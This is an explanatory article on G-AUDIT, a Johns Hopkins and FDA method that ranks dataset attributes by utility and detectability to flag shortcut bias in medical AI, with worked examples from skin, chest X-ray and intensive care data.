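# G-AUDIT, the Johns Hopkins and FDA tool for finding hidden bias in medical AI datasets

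## The tool and the problem it was built for

G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing) is a method for finding hidden bias in medical AI datasets. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built it with colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The university announced it in a July 2026 news release by Jill Rosen, which Targeted News Service carried on 24 July. The study appeared in the journal npj Digital Medicine, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

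G-AUDIT examines a dataset without needing a diagnostic model, so it can be used before one is built. The user supplies the data and any recorded facts about each sample, such as the patient's age, the clinic, the camera or the year. The tool ranks these facts by the risk that a model will use them instead of signs of disease. A fact ranks high if knowing it helps predict the diagnosis (its utility) and if software can work it out from the image or text alone (its detectability). *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the results as hypotheses. Someone with medical knowledge still has to decide whether a high-ranking fact is a flaw in the dataset or a legitimate clue.

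### Training, testing and AUC

The models at issue learn from labelled examples. The input data, X, might be an image, a passage of a clinical note or a row of measurements. The task label, Y, is the answer the model should give, such as malignant or benign. An attribute, A, is a recorded fact about the sample, such as the clinic it came from. Developers typically train on X and Y and leave A out. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make its answers match the labels as closely as possible, and the model can use any feature of X that improves the match. If X contains traces of A that help predict Y, the model can therefore learn to rely on them even though A was left out.

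Developers hold back part of the data to test how well the model works. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, describe the usual split into three: a training set the model learns from, a tuning set for choosing its settings, and a test set for measuring its performance on samples it has never received. The test score is meant to estimate how the model will perform on future patients, which works only if the test set resembles the data the model will be used on elsewhere.

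Most of these studies measure a model's performance by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, with a tie counting as half. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

### Two clinics and a smartphone

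To explain the problem, the researchers describe photographs of skin lesions from two clinics. One treats patients at high risk of skin cancer, and the other is a general dermatology practice that sees far fewer cancers. The clinics use different cameras, and staff at the high-risk clinic often place a ruler beside a lesion to track its growth. ICT&health presents these photographs as a dataset the team examined, but the skin images in the preprint come from a different, public collection, so the two clinics are best taken as an illustration.

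Suppose, for illustration, that the pooled dataset has 200 malignant lesions, 180 of them from the high-risk clinic, and 1,000 benign ones, 800 of them from the general practice. A model that recognises only the ruler and the camera, and has learned nothing about skin, gives every photograph from the high-risk clinic the same high score and every other photograph the same low score. In a random pair of one malignant and one benign lesion, the chance that the malignant one comes from the high-risk clinic and the benign one from the general practice is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The model ranks all of those pairs correctly. In another 26% of pairs, both photographs come from the same clinic and tie, which adds 0.13 because ties count as half. The resulting AUC is 0.85, which a developer could easily mistake for diagnostic skill.

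A test set picked at random from the same two clinics' photographs cannot reveal the mistake, because it has the same mixture of clinics, cameras and rulers as the training set. The trick works as well on the test photographs as it did in training. Gathering ten times as many photographs from those clinics would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise.

Then a patient photographs a mole at home with a smartphone. The photo has no ruler in it, and the camera belongs to neither clinic. If the imaginary model gives every phone picture the same score, its AUC drops to 0.5. A real model would probably have learned some signs of cancer too, so its AUC would fall less, but the missing ruler could still push its scores towards benign and make it miss a cancer. Mathias Unberath, the senior researcher, concluded "You have just created health disparity" when he told this story in The Jerusalem Post's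 *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*.

Machine-learning researchers use the word "shortcut" for a feature like the ruler, which predicts the label in one dataset but has no valid medical link to it. They also speak of the Clever Hans effect, named after an early twentieth-century horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to his handler's body language. ICT&health describes a modern counterpart, in which a model meant to predict a person's gender from photographs of the eyes relied mainly on mascara. Nobody noticed either problem at first because the answers were often right.

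A developer who already suspected that the model was relying on the clinic could test it on each clinic's data separately. Within either clinic, the imaginary model rates both members of every pair equally, so its score falls to 0.5. But a medical dataset may record dozens of attributes, which makes it hard to know which one to split by.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Something close to the two-clinic story happened with real hospitals. Zech and colleagues assembled 158,323 chest radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient network at Indiana University. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained a convolutional neural network, a standard type of image model, on pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on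 new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

They then tried a trivial rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked each case by how common pneumonia was at its hospital. That rule scored 0.861 on the pooled test set. The arithmetic is the same as for the rulers. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH, and those two shares average close to 0.86.

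The rule works only if the hospital is known, and the same would be true of a network that used the same trick. The team trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the image alone, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH radiographs and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Laterality labels, the small markers that show which side of the body is which, were among the influential features. Drenkow and colleagues point out that such a hospital-specific token may occupy only a few pixels and still serve as a shortcut.

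When the hospitals were scored separately, the pooled model's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images. Differences between hospitals can't help the model rank images from a single hospital, so much of the higher combined score presumably came from telling the hospitals apart.

The pooled model still did better in Indiana than networks trained on one source, scoring 0.815 compared with 0.725 for NIH alone and 0.756 for Mount Sinai alone. These figures are rough because Indiana supplied only 39 images with pneumonia (the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885). The pooled model's internal score was misleading because it greatly overstated how well the model would perform elsewhere.

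Zech and colleagues also tested whether the difference in disease rates was responsible. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the model scored higher on the internal test but not in Indiana. This experiment is stronger evidence than the original comparison because it varied the imbalance directly. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully assess what else differed between the hospitals.

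In a more extreme case, during the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so every systematic difference between the sources correlated perfectly with the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a similar dataset from 408 positive radiographs, which others had collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their models did well on held-out images from this dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain.

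The team tested several possible innocent explanations for the drop. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, showed the same gap, so an overly complex network was not the cause. "Positive" might also have had different meanings in the two datasets, since some of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but no visible signs on the X-ray. The team relabelled the Spanish images to count as positive only cases in which a radiologist had noted evidence of the disease, but the gap remained.

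They also used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, to find the features the models were using. The maps often highlighted laterality markers and arrows as well as the lungs. To check this, the team swapped the markers between positive and negative images. Inserting a marker of the style more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the models were also using how patients were positioned.

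Better data collection did not eliminate the problem. DeGrave and colleagues trained further models on the Valencia images, whose positives and negatives came from the same region and were published by the same research team. These models also scored high on their own test set and low outside it. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap* reports a similar result for networks trained to tell COVID-19 from pneumonia. Its researchers removed large age differences between the patient groups, avoided low-resolution images taken from PDFs, and cropped each picture to the lungs, but the networks still detected cues to the images' source. One possible reason is that sicker patients lie down for an X-ray while others stand. Another is that a hospital may keep one machine for its COVID-19 ward, and that machine may leave a recognisable signature in its images.

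### Marks and tubes that follow the diagnosis

In the hospital cases the cue came from where the image was made, but it can also come from a doctor who has already examined the patient. The Jerusalem Post describes a skin-lesion model that learned to associate clinicians' ink markings with malignancy and produced 40% more false positives (benign lesions it called malignant) on images with them. The newspaper does not name the study or specify whether the 40% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. The mechanism is plausible because clinicians have more reason to mark a lesion that worries them.

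Chest drains can create a similar shortcut. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A model that learns to find the tube will do well on a test set full of treated patients, but it may miss the patients who need it most, those who have no tube because nobody has spotted their collapsed lung yet. Drenkow and colleagues cite this case together with the COVID-19 work, and note that researchers found both kinds of shortcut by inspecting the images. Drenkow and colleagues say G-AUDIT would have detected them automatically, but it could have done so only if someone had already recorded the drain or the marker as an attribute.

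### Do newer models still do this?

The answer is probably yes, though the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less direct than that from the X-ray studies. Dartmouth Health describes a study, led by its own researchers and published in Scientific Reports, in which models appeared to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient drank beer. Knees carry no such information, so the models must have used something else that correlated with the answer. A high score is therefore not proof of a medical discovery. Brandon Hill, a co-author, warns against "presuming that the model 'sees' the same way we do."

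Drenkow and colleagues ran a more controlled test as part of the G-AUDIT work. They added an artificial mark to skin images, controlling how closely it matched the diagnosis, and trained a Swin Transformer, a newer design than the networks in the X-ray studies above. They then reversed the link between mark and diagnosis in the test images. The AUC was about 0.2 lower when the mark was as strongly associated with the diagnosis as the real attributes they had measured in the dataset. An artificial mark is easier to detect than most natural cues, so this drop is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The test does show that a newer network will still learn a shortcut when one is present in the data.

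Other researchers still treat the problem as open. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* concerns shortcut reliance in cancer models built on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour data. *SHORTKIT-ML* is a toolkit for finding shortcuts in embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent a medical image. New tools are weaker evidence that the problem persists than a measured failure in a hospital, but models can still learn shortcuts because training still rewards whatever predicts the label.

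### From checking models to checking data

One obvious remedy is to test a model on data from elsewhere. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, a lead author on a 2024 Nature Medicine paper about bias in medical-image models, advises hospitals to evaluate outside models on their own patients, because a model that is fair on the developer's data may not be fair on theirs. This is good advice, and the Indiana and Valencia tests show how much such a check can uncover.

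But an outside test can miss shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, about as reliably in the new hospitals as in the old. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a model that infers sex from the image will score better in both, and the outside test will not reveal the shortcut. They estimated that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of the disease. An outside test also has to wait until the model has been trained, and a poor result does not show which feature caused it.

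The Johns Hopkins and FDA researchers examined the data instead. Their first version, presented for computer vision in *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), already paired utility with detectability. They objected that existing audits relied on rules of thumb or broad aims such as non-discrimination to decide what to examine. Those aims direct attention to age, sex and race, and would not lead an auditor to check for a ruler.

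G-AUDIT extends the approach from images to text and tables. The team tried it on photographs of skin lesions, clinical notes that may contain stigmatising language about patients, and intensive care records. The eight authors include all five from *Data AUDIT*, and three of the eight work at the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health. They posted the preprint in March 2025, revised it that June, and published the work in a journal in 2026.

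Drenkow and colleagues argue that earlier methods each addressed part of the problem. Some compared patient groups in a dataset's records without testing whether the images or text revealed a patient's group. Others showed that a model could detect an attribute such as race from an image, but not that the attribute would help it predict the diagnosis. Methods that connected attributes to a model's accuracy needed a trained model, and their results depended on how that model was built. An audit of the data needs only one run for each combination of dataset and task, however many models developers later train on the data.

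The preprint calls G-AUDIT the first known fully quantitative method for measuring dataset bias across both clinical and imaging factors. *Data AUDIT* had introduced the central idea for images two years earlier, so G-AUDIT is new mainly in that it works across different kinds of data. The team expects to develop it further and, according to ICT&health, sees uses outside healthcare.

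## Preparing an audit: labels, recorded attributes and the direction of cause

G-AUDIT's scores depend on choices the auditor makes beforehand. The auditor has to define the task, list the attributes, sort the records into categories that software can count, and judge whether the disease shapes the data or the data come before it.

### The task and its label

An audit applies to one dataset paired with one task. Suppose a clinic started sending in melanomas in a particular year. The year then helps predict malignancy, but it may not help predict whether a lesion is on the arm or the back. An audit of the same photographs with a different label would therefore rank the attributes differently.

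The auditor should use exactly the label that the developers intend to train on, because even regrouping the diagnostic categories creates a new task. The skin images come from ISIC 2019, a public collection with 25,331 training images and seven diagnostic categories, which Drenkow and colleagues reduced to malignant and benign. If one camera had taken most of the pictures of one benign condition and a second camera most of the pictures of another, the camera would be a strong clue to the seven-way label but perhaps a weak one to the two-way label.

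The label for clinical notes needs careful definition because the same word can mean different things. Writing that "the patient claims" something can imply doubt about the patient's honesty, while a note about insurance claims does not. The team used 5,201 passages, each made up of a keyword and the ten words on either side of it, and at least two annotators judged each passage independently. The three tasks covered doubts about credibility, comments on whether patients follow medical advice, and descriptions of appearance or demeanour. Each task had its own keywords and therefore its own passages, so the team in effect audited three datasets.

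### Which attributes to list

G-AUDIT can score only the attributes it receives. It helps to group them by whether they describe the patient, how the data were acquired, or the care setting. The attributes in the three audits are grouped this way below.

| Data | Patient | Acquisition | Care setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin images | age, sex, skin colour, place on the body | image height, image width, year | none |
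| Clinical notes | sex, race | none | clinical specialty |
| Intensive care records | ethnicity, insurance | whether each of 12 measurements is missing | 12 treatments, such as ventilation or dopamine |

The groups overlap. For example, all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in the clinical notes are female, so the specialty partly indicates the patient's sex.

Another way to build the list is to follow the data from the patient to the finished file. *A generalizability analysis framework for bias resilience*, a paper on screening for diabetic eye disease, locates the sources of bias in how subjects are selected and how images are acquired, prepared and processed. Preparation is easy to forget, but if one clinic compresses its photographs more heavily than another, compression is a candidate attribute too. Pavlak and colleagues compressed 1,000 skin images, choosing malignant ones more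 often, and found that models learned to rely on the traces of compression.

Attributes can come from sources other than the original medical record. Pavlak and colleagues audited HAM10000, an older skin collection from two sites, using metadata that other researchers had published for it. Their attributes included the data source, the presence of a ruler and the presence of gentian violet, an ink clinicians use to mark skin. An auditor who suspects that rulers introduce bias can also ask someone to note which photographs contain them.

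The care setting belongs on the list even when developers are mainly worried about discrimination. In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis* (2026), one disease classifier's performance fell from 0.74 to 0.65 when the researchers removed the effects of the site from its images, but changed by only 0.004 when they removed the effects of sex. Sex could matter more in another classifier.

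It seems better to score attributes even if they have an obvious medical connection to the disease. Age, for example, can be a risk factor and also differ between two clinics because of how they recruited patients. Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and place on the body out of their ranking of concerns because of such connections, while the later skin audit scored all three. Before seeing the ranking, the auditor can write down which links to expect, which makes it harder to invent a medical explanation afterwards. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* gives a useful pair of examples: diagnoses may well vary with a patient's age, but the mix of slide scanners should not.

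### How a file's width can stand in for a clinic

Image height, image width and year have nothing to do with cancer, but Drenkow and colleagues included them because they can act as proxies (substitutes) for the camera or the clinic, which the audit did not have as attributes. Cameras save pictures in particular sizes, and a clinic may use the same camera for years. If a specialist clinic's files are all 1,024 pixels wide and a general practice's are all 600, the width identifies the clinic as well as its name would. The year can also help identify the clinic or camera when clinics contribute pictures in batches or replace their equipment.

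The team resized and cropped every image to 224 by 224 pixels before training on it. This removes the original width, but a network could still infer it from other cues. Shrinking a large picture and a small one to the same size can leave different amounts of blur, and squeezing a wide picture into a square distorts it. The original cameras may also differ in colour or lighting. Drenkow and colleagues found that much of the information about width survived these changes.

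An auditor can therefore use a proxy to decide where to look next. If width ranks high, it makes sense to find out which cameras and clinics produced the different widths, because deleting the width from the spreadsheet would not change the images.

### Turning records into categories

The scores depend on counting how often each attribute value occurs with each label, and this method fails if nearly every value is unique. If no two patients had the same recorded weight, each weight would identify one patient and appear to predict that patient's diagnosis perfectly. The auditor avoids this by grouping continuous values into bins.

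For the skin images, the team divided each patient's age by five and rounded down, which gave 18 age bins. Patients aged 40 to 44, for example, share a bin. The team binned image height, image width and year in a similar way. The choice of bins can hide differences between images. If two cameras produce images 1,000 and 1,024 pixels wide and both widths fall in the same bin, the binned widths no longer distinguish the cameras.

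For continuous values in the intensive care data, the team used the Freedman–Diaconis rule, which statisticians devised for drawing histograms. It sets

bin width = 2 × IQR / ∛n,

where n is the number of values and IQR, the interquartile range, is the span of the middle half of them. Suppose the middle half of patients' heart rates span 20 beats per minute. With the 34,386 records in this dataset, the cube root of n is about 32.5 and each bin is about 1.2 beats wide, so a range of 120 beats needs nearly 100 bins. With 1,000 patients, each bin would be 4 beats wide and 30 would do. The rule gives finer bins when there are more data to fill them, but it takes no account of the label, and it breaks down if more than three quarters of the patients share one value, because the IQR is then zero. It may have had little to do in this audit, since the 40 candidate attributes in the preprint's appendix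 are all coded as yes or no.

Small categories need to be merged or dropped. Drenkow and colleagues did this with categories of fewer than 100 members, such as Guatemalan and Honduran ethnicity. To measure detectability, they split the data into several parts, or folds, and test a model on each fold after training it on the others. With three folds, a category of 100 patients has about 33 in each. If one in ten of those patients died, each fold would contain only about three deaths, too few to learn from or to test on. Merging may hide a problem confined to one small group, or to a clinic that contributed 90 patients.

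Duplicates also need attention. Pavlak and colleagues kept 7,387 of HAM10000's 10,015 images after removing repeated pictures of the same lesion. If two pictures of one mole were in different folds, a network could identify the clinic by matching the mole, without having learned anything general about that clinic's pictures.

### Missing values

In the skin audit, the team excluded every image with any missing attribute value. All the attributes were therefore scored on the same images, which makes the ranking fair, but this rule can exclude many images. If each of the seven attributes were missing from 10% of images, independently of the others, only 48% of the images would remain. The preprint does not give the number that remained.

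Losing images at random would mainly make the estimates less precise, but gaps that follow a pattern are a greater danger. If one of two clinics never records skin colour, dropping incomplete records removes that clinic entirely. The audit would then find no difference between clinics, even though the developers might still train their model on images from both. An auditor can check for this by comparing the excluded images with the rest, at least on the label and any attributes they do have. Instead of dropping incomplete records, the auditor can exclude an image only from the scores that need its missing value, or keep "not recorded" as a category.

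In the intensive care audit, by contrast, 12 of the 40 attributes record whether a particular measurement, such as temperature, potassium or bilirubin, is missing. A missing result could help to predict death, because it may mean that the patient seemed well enough not to need the test or that the hospital does not order it routinely. It is also easy to detect, since the dataset marks a missing temperature with a negative number that is impossible as a body temperature.

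Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, likewise treat missing data as a separate type of bias from proxies and poor representation of some groups. Recording only whether a value is missing still discards the reason. A lost blood sample and a decision not to take one look identical in the table, though only the decision reflects a doctor's judgement. The ethnicity categories in the intensive care data keep a little more of this information, because they distinguish patients who declined to answer from those whose answer staff were "unable to obtain". Some of the second group were plausibly unconscious on arrival, in which case the ethnicity field would partly measure how ill they were.

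### When the disease shapes the image

Utility measures only whether the attribute and the label are linked, so the auditor can compute it without knowing the direction of cause. Detectability is harder to assess, because an attribute can seem visible in an image when only the disease is visible.

In the imaginary skin cancer example, the high-risk clinic supplied 180 malignant lesions and 200 benign ones, and the general practice supplied 20 and 800. If both used the same camera and neither used rulers, the photographs would contain no trace of the clinic. A surrogate model trained to predict the clinic from the photograph could still learn to recognise cancer and answer "high-risk clinic" whenever it found some. It would be right for 980 of the 1,200 photographs, or 82%, compared with 68% for always answering "general practice". The clinic would look detectable, even though the model had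 only learned to recognise cancer.

Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this with an "invisible artifact". They left the images unchanged and invented a random attribute that was more common among malignant lesions. Networks predicted the attribute well above chance. Once the team controlled for the diagnosis, its apparent detectability was statistically indistinguishable from zero. To check that this control did not hide real traces, they added visual noise to images, and the method still detected noise too faint for people to see.

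Controlling for the label in this way is called conditioning on it. It suits cases where the disease changes the image, as melanoma changes the look of the skin. G-AUDIT conditions on the label by training one surrogate on malignant lesions and another on benign ones, so neither can use the difference between the two groups. If the label is continuous, the auditor first divides it into narrow ranges.

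Separate training may not be enough. In the example, 90% of the malignant lesions come from the high-risk clinic, so the surrogate trained on them could answer "high-risk clinic" every time, while the one trained on benign lesions could always answer "general practice". Their pooled answers would again be right for 980 photographs. Drenkow and colleagues describe pooling the predictions before scoring them, and say only that separate training reduces the label's influence. For the clinical notes, they also gave each class equal weight in training, which should weaken the effect. *Data AUDIT* handled this better. Pavlak and colleagues trained one surrogate on all the data, then scored its predictions within each label group, where an answer that never changes carries no information. An auditor using separate surrogates would be wise to score them this way too.

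### When the label is a common effect

In the intensive care data the order is reversed, because the measurements come from a patient's first 24 hours in the unit and the label records whether the patient died. Death is a collider, the statistical term for a common effect of two or more causes. Conditioning on the label selects patients by that effect, which can make its causes appear related when they are not.

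Drenkow and colleagues illustrate this with trauma and disease. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, half have trauma and half have a disease, the two conditions are independent, and either one is always fatal.

| Trauma | Disease | Patients | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 25 | died |
| yes | no | 25 | died |
| no | yes | 25 | died |
| no | no | 25 | survived |

Among all 100 patients, half of those with trauma have the disease and so do half of those without it, so knowing about the trauma doesn't help predict the disease. Of the 75 who died, 25 had no trauma. They must all have had the disease, because trauma and the disease are the only causes of death in this example. The other 50 had trauma, and only 25 of them had the disease. Among the patients who died, the probability of disease is therefore 1 without trauma and 1/2 with it, even though neither condition affects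 the other.

Suppose the attribute is trauma and the input data contain information only about the disease. A surrogate trained only on the patients who died could rank those without the disease as more likely to have had trauma, with an AUC of 0.75. Across all 100 patients, its AUC would be 0.5, which is correct because the data contain no information about trauma. Conditioning on death would therefore wrongly place trauma near the top of the auditor's list, so Drenkow and colleagues train on all patients together when the data come before the label.

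### When nobody knows the direction

The direction of cause between a label and the data it describes is not always obvious. A biopsy result reflects a disease that was already changing the skin when someone took the photograph. But if a doctor assigned the label by looking at the photograph, the image helped to produce the label. The direction is also ambiguous for stigmatising language in clinical notes, because a clinician's attitude may shape the words of a note, while the annotators' label depends on the words they read.

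The March 2025 version of Drenkow and colleagues' preprint required experts to settle the direction of cause in advance. The June revision computes detectability in both directions and lets experts rule one out if they can. The two scores differed little for the clinical notes, but the trauma example shows that the choice of direction can matter for other data.

If the score is high both with and without conditioning, the attribute is a concern whichever causal direction is right. A high score that drops sharply after conditioning suggests that the surrogate was detecting the disease, provided the disease shapes the data. A score that is high only after conditioning may indicate a collider. If medical knowledge cannot settle the direction of cause, it is safer to report both scores and keep the attribute on the list for further checks. Drenkow and colleagues hope to detect the direction automatically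 in future work.

### Computing cost, reuse and code

Utility takes almost no computing, because it needs only the labels and the table of attributes. Detectability needs a surrogate network for each attribute and each fold. With seven attributes and three folds, a skin audit would require 21 networks without conditioning and 42 with it. The 42 take about as much computing in total as the 21, since each trains on only part of the data, so running both versions roughly doubles the computing needed. To limit the computing, the team used ResNet18, a small image network, starting from publicly available weights and training it for ten passes through the data. They acknowledge that the method will need further work to remain practical for very large datasets or long lists of attributes.

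To add another attribute, the auditor only has to train surrogates for that attribute. For a new task on the same data, Drenkow and colleagues say the auditor can keep the existing attribute predictions and recompute the scores with the new labels. This works directly for surrogates trained on all the data. Surrogates trained separately on malignant and benign lesions depend on the old label, so a new label would presumably require new surrogates. If the inputs also change, as they did between the three sets of clinical notes, little can be reused.

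The skin images and intensive care records are public, so another team could try to repeat those two audits. The clinical notes contain identifiable information, and Johns Hopkins cannot share them. The researchers say in the preprint that they will release all the code needed to run the experiment on other datasets, but they give no link, and no public repository appears to exist under G-AUDIT's name. *SHORTKIT-ML* is public, but it checks a model, not a dataset. Until the G-AUDIT code is available, a hospital that wants to run an audit may have to write its own version from the published description.

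## Measuring utility and detectability

After preparation, the auditor has a table with a label and attribute values for every sample. G-AUDIT uses the same measure of information to compute each attribute's utility and detectability. The mathematician Claude Shannon introduced this measure in 1948 to study communication.

### Entropy

Information here means a reduction in uncertainty, so the calculation starts by putting a number on uncertainty. If an event has probability p, its surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. Heads on a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit, an event with a one-in-eight chance has 3 bits, and a certain event has none. Entropy, written H, is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

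H = sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all outcomes

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the benign-or-malignant label in a dataset where half the lesions are malignant. If only one lesion in a hundred is malignant, the entropy is 0.08 bits, because "benign" is almost always the right guess.

The rest of the calculation is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose two clinics contribute 500 photographs each:

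| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic 1 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Clinic 2 | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Both | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

A photograph picked at random from the 1,000 has a 35% chance of showing a malignant lesion. A malignant outcome has a surprise of 1.515 bits, and a benign outcome has 0.621. The entropy of the label, H(Y), is 0.35 × 1.515 + 0.65 × 0.621, or about 0.934 bits.

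### Utility

Now suppose the person learns which clinic the photograph came from. At clinic 1, 60% of lesions are malignant, so the entropy is 0.971 bits. At clinic 2, 10% are malignant, and the entropy is 0.469 bits. Each clinic supplied half the photographs, so the average remaining uncertainty, H(Y|A), is about 0.720 bits.

Utility is the difference between the two, which is the mutual information of the attribute and the label:

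MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A) = 0.934 − 0.720 = 0.214 bits

Knowing the clinic removes about 23% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis. All of that reduction comes from clinic 2. Learning that a photograph came from clinic 1 slightly increases the uncertainty, because 60% is closer to an even split than 35%, but knowing the clinic can never increase the average uncertainty over all photographs.

If both clinics had a cancer rate of 35%, knowing the clinic would not help predict the diagnosis, and the mutual information would be zero. If every malignant lesion came from one clinic and every benign lesion from the other, the mutual information would reach its maximum of 0.934 bits. A model that recognised only the clinic would have an AUC of 0.77, even though the mutual information is only 0.214 bits.

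Mutual information works for categories with no natural order, such as places on the body, and for patterns that rise and fall, whereas ordinary correlation measures straight-line trends. If most of a collection's melanomas were added in one year midway through its history, the year could have almost no correlation with malignancy and still have high utility.

### Adjusting for entropy and chance

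Raw mutual information is a poor basis for comparing attributes. It can't exceed the entropy of the label or of the attribute, so it can only be small when a dataset has few cancers or an attribute hardly varies. It also tends to be above zero even for an attribute unrelated to the label, and this inflates the scores of attributes with many categories more than those with few. If someone sorted the 1,000 photographs at random into 50 groups of 20, some groups would happen to contain more cancers than others, and the groups would seem to carry about 0.035 bits about the diagnosis. Two random groups of 500 would seem to carry only about 0.0007 bits.

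Drenkow and colleagues adjust for both problems, citing work by Vinh, Epps and Bailey on comparing two ways of sorting the same items into groups. The general form of that adjustment is

adjusted score = (observed − expected by chance) / (maximum − expected by chance)

The result is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. It can fall slightly below 0 when the match is a little worse than chance.

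The maximum can be the smaller of the two entropies, the larger, or an average, and the G-AUDIT preprint does not specify which it uses. The choice hardly matters in the clinic example, because the label has an entropy of 0.934 bits and the clinic has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. The adjusted utility is between 0.21 and 0.23 with any of the three.

The choice matters much more for an attribute with many categories. Suppose patients' ages fell evenly into 18 bins, giving age an entropy of 4.17 bits, and age shared 0.214 bits with the label, as the clinic did. Its adjusted utility would be about 0.22 with the smaller entropy as the maximum and about 0.05 with the larger. Age would rank level with the clinic under the first choice and far below it under the second. Anyone who writes their own version of G-AUDIT should report which maximum they used.

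The adjustment for chance also removes false alarms from attributes whose values are nearly all unique, such as exact weights. Randomly reassigning the weights would produce the same perfect score, so the adjusted score is zero. But the adjustment would also hide a real link between weight and disease, so the weights still need to be binned.

### The faithfulness assumption

G-AUDIT relies on an assumption called faithfulness, which Drenkow and colleagues use to mean that if an attribute and the label are related, their mutual information is greater than zero. This assumption can fail when two effects cancel out. Clinic 1 might have older patients than Clinic 2, which raises its cancer rate, but send its most suspicious lesions straight to a surgeon without photographing them, which lowers the rate among its photographs. If the two effects balanced exactly, both clinics' photographs would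 show the same cancer rate, and the clinic attribute would have zero utility.

Exact balance would be a rare coincidence. It would also be fairly harmless if a model recognised only the clinic, since the clinic alone would not help it predict the label. A model that could also estimate the patient's age might still gain from recognising the clinic, because the label's probability for a 70-year-old would differ between clinics.

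Pavlak and colleagues state the assumption in the opposite direction, saying it implies a causal relationship whenever the mutual information is above zero. That inference needs more caution. Clinic 1 has more cancers because people at high risk go there, not because it causes cancer. Pavlak and colleagues do add that an audit aims to find whether a relationship exists and how strong it is, not necessarily what kind it is, and high utility is best read in that limited sense.

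### Detectability, step by step

A model that receives only the photograph can't use the clinic unless the photograph gives it away. G-AUDIT tests this with surrogate models. For the clinic, the basic procedure is:

1. Divide the photographs into several folds.
2. Set one fold aside and train a surrogate on the others to predict the clinic.
3. Use that surrogate to predict the clinic for every photograph in the fold set aside.
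4. Repeat with a new surrogate for each fold, until every photograph has a prediction.
5. Pool the predictions and compute the information they share with the recorded clinics, MI(A;Â), where Â ("A-hat") is the predicted attribute.

G-AUDIT uses cross-validation, so every prediction comes from a surrogate that did not train on that photograph. A large network can memorise its training photographs, and its predictions on them would give little evidence of whether the clinic is visible in general. A single split into training and test sets would also avoid this problem, but it would score only the test photographs, and an audit should cover the whole dataset.

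Pavlak and colleagues split their 7,387 skin images into three folds, so each surrogate had about 4,925 images available and made predictions for the other 2,462 or so. They held back a tenth of the available images to choose the best version of each surrogate, so the test images were not used for training or for that choice.

Detectability rises more slowly than the surrogate's accuracy. With two clinics of equal size, a surrogate that is right half the time provides 0 bits of information about the recorded clinic, out of a possible 1 bit. If it is equally accurate for both clinics, being right 75% of the time gives 0.19 bits, 90% gives 0.53 and 99% gives 0.92. A detectability of 0.5 therefore means that the surrogate is usually right.

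Detectability can be underestimated when an attribute is rare. If only 5% of photographs contain a ruler, a surrogate can be right 95% of the time by always predicting "no ruler". A constant prediction carries no information, so the ruler could get a detectability of zero even if the network had learned something about rulers. Pavlak and colleagues made this less likely by using balanced sampling, which presents the rarer class more often during training.

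### Choosing the surrogate

The surrogate has to suit the data. For the clinical notes, Drenkow and colleagues adapted BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. For the intensive care records, they compared six kinds of model, from logistic regression to a transformer built for tables. For images, they chose the small ResNet18 because they judged it powerful enough and less prone than larger networks to overfitting or unstable training.

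Apart from estimation error, a surrogate can only underestimate how much the data reveal. Its prediction is calculated from the photograph, so it can't contain more information about the clinic than the photograph does. A low score may mean that the clinic can't be detected from the photograph, or that the surrogate was too weak or had too few examples to detect it.

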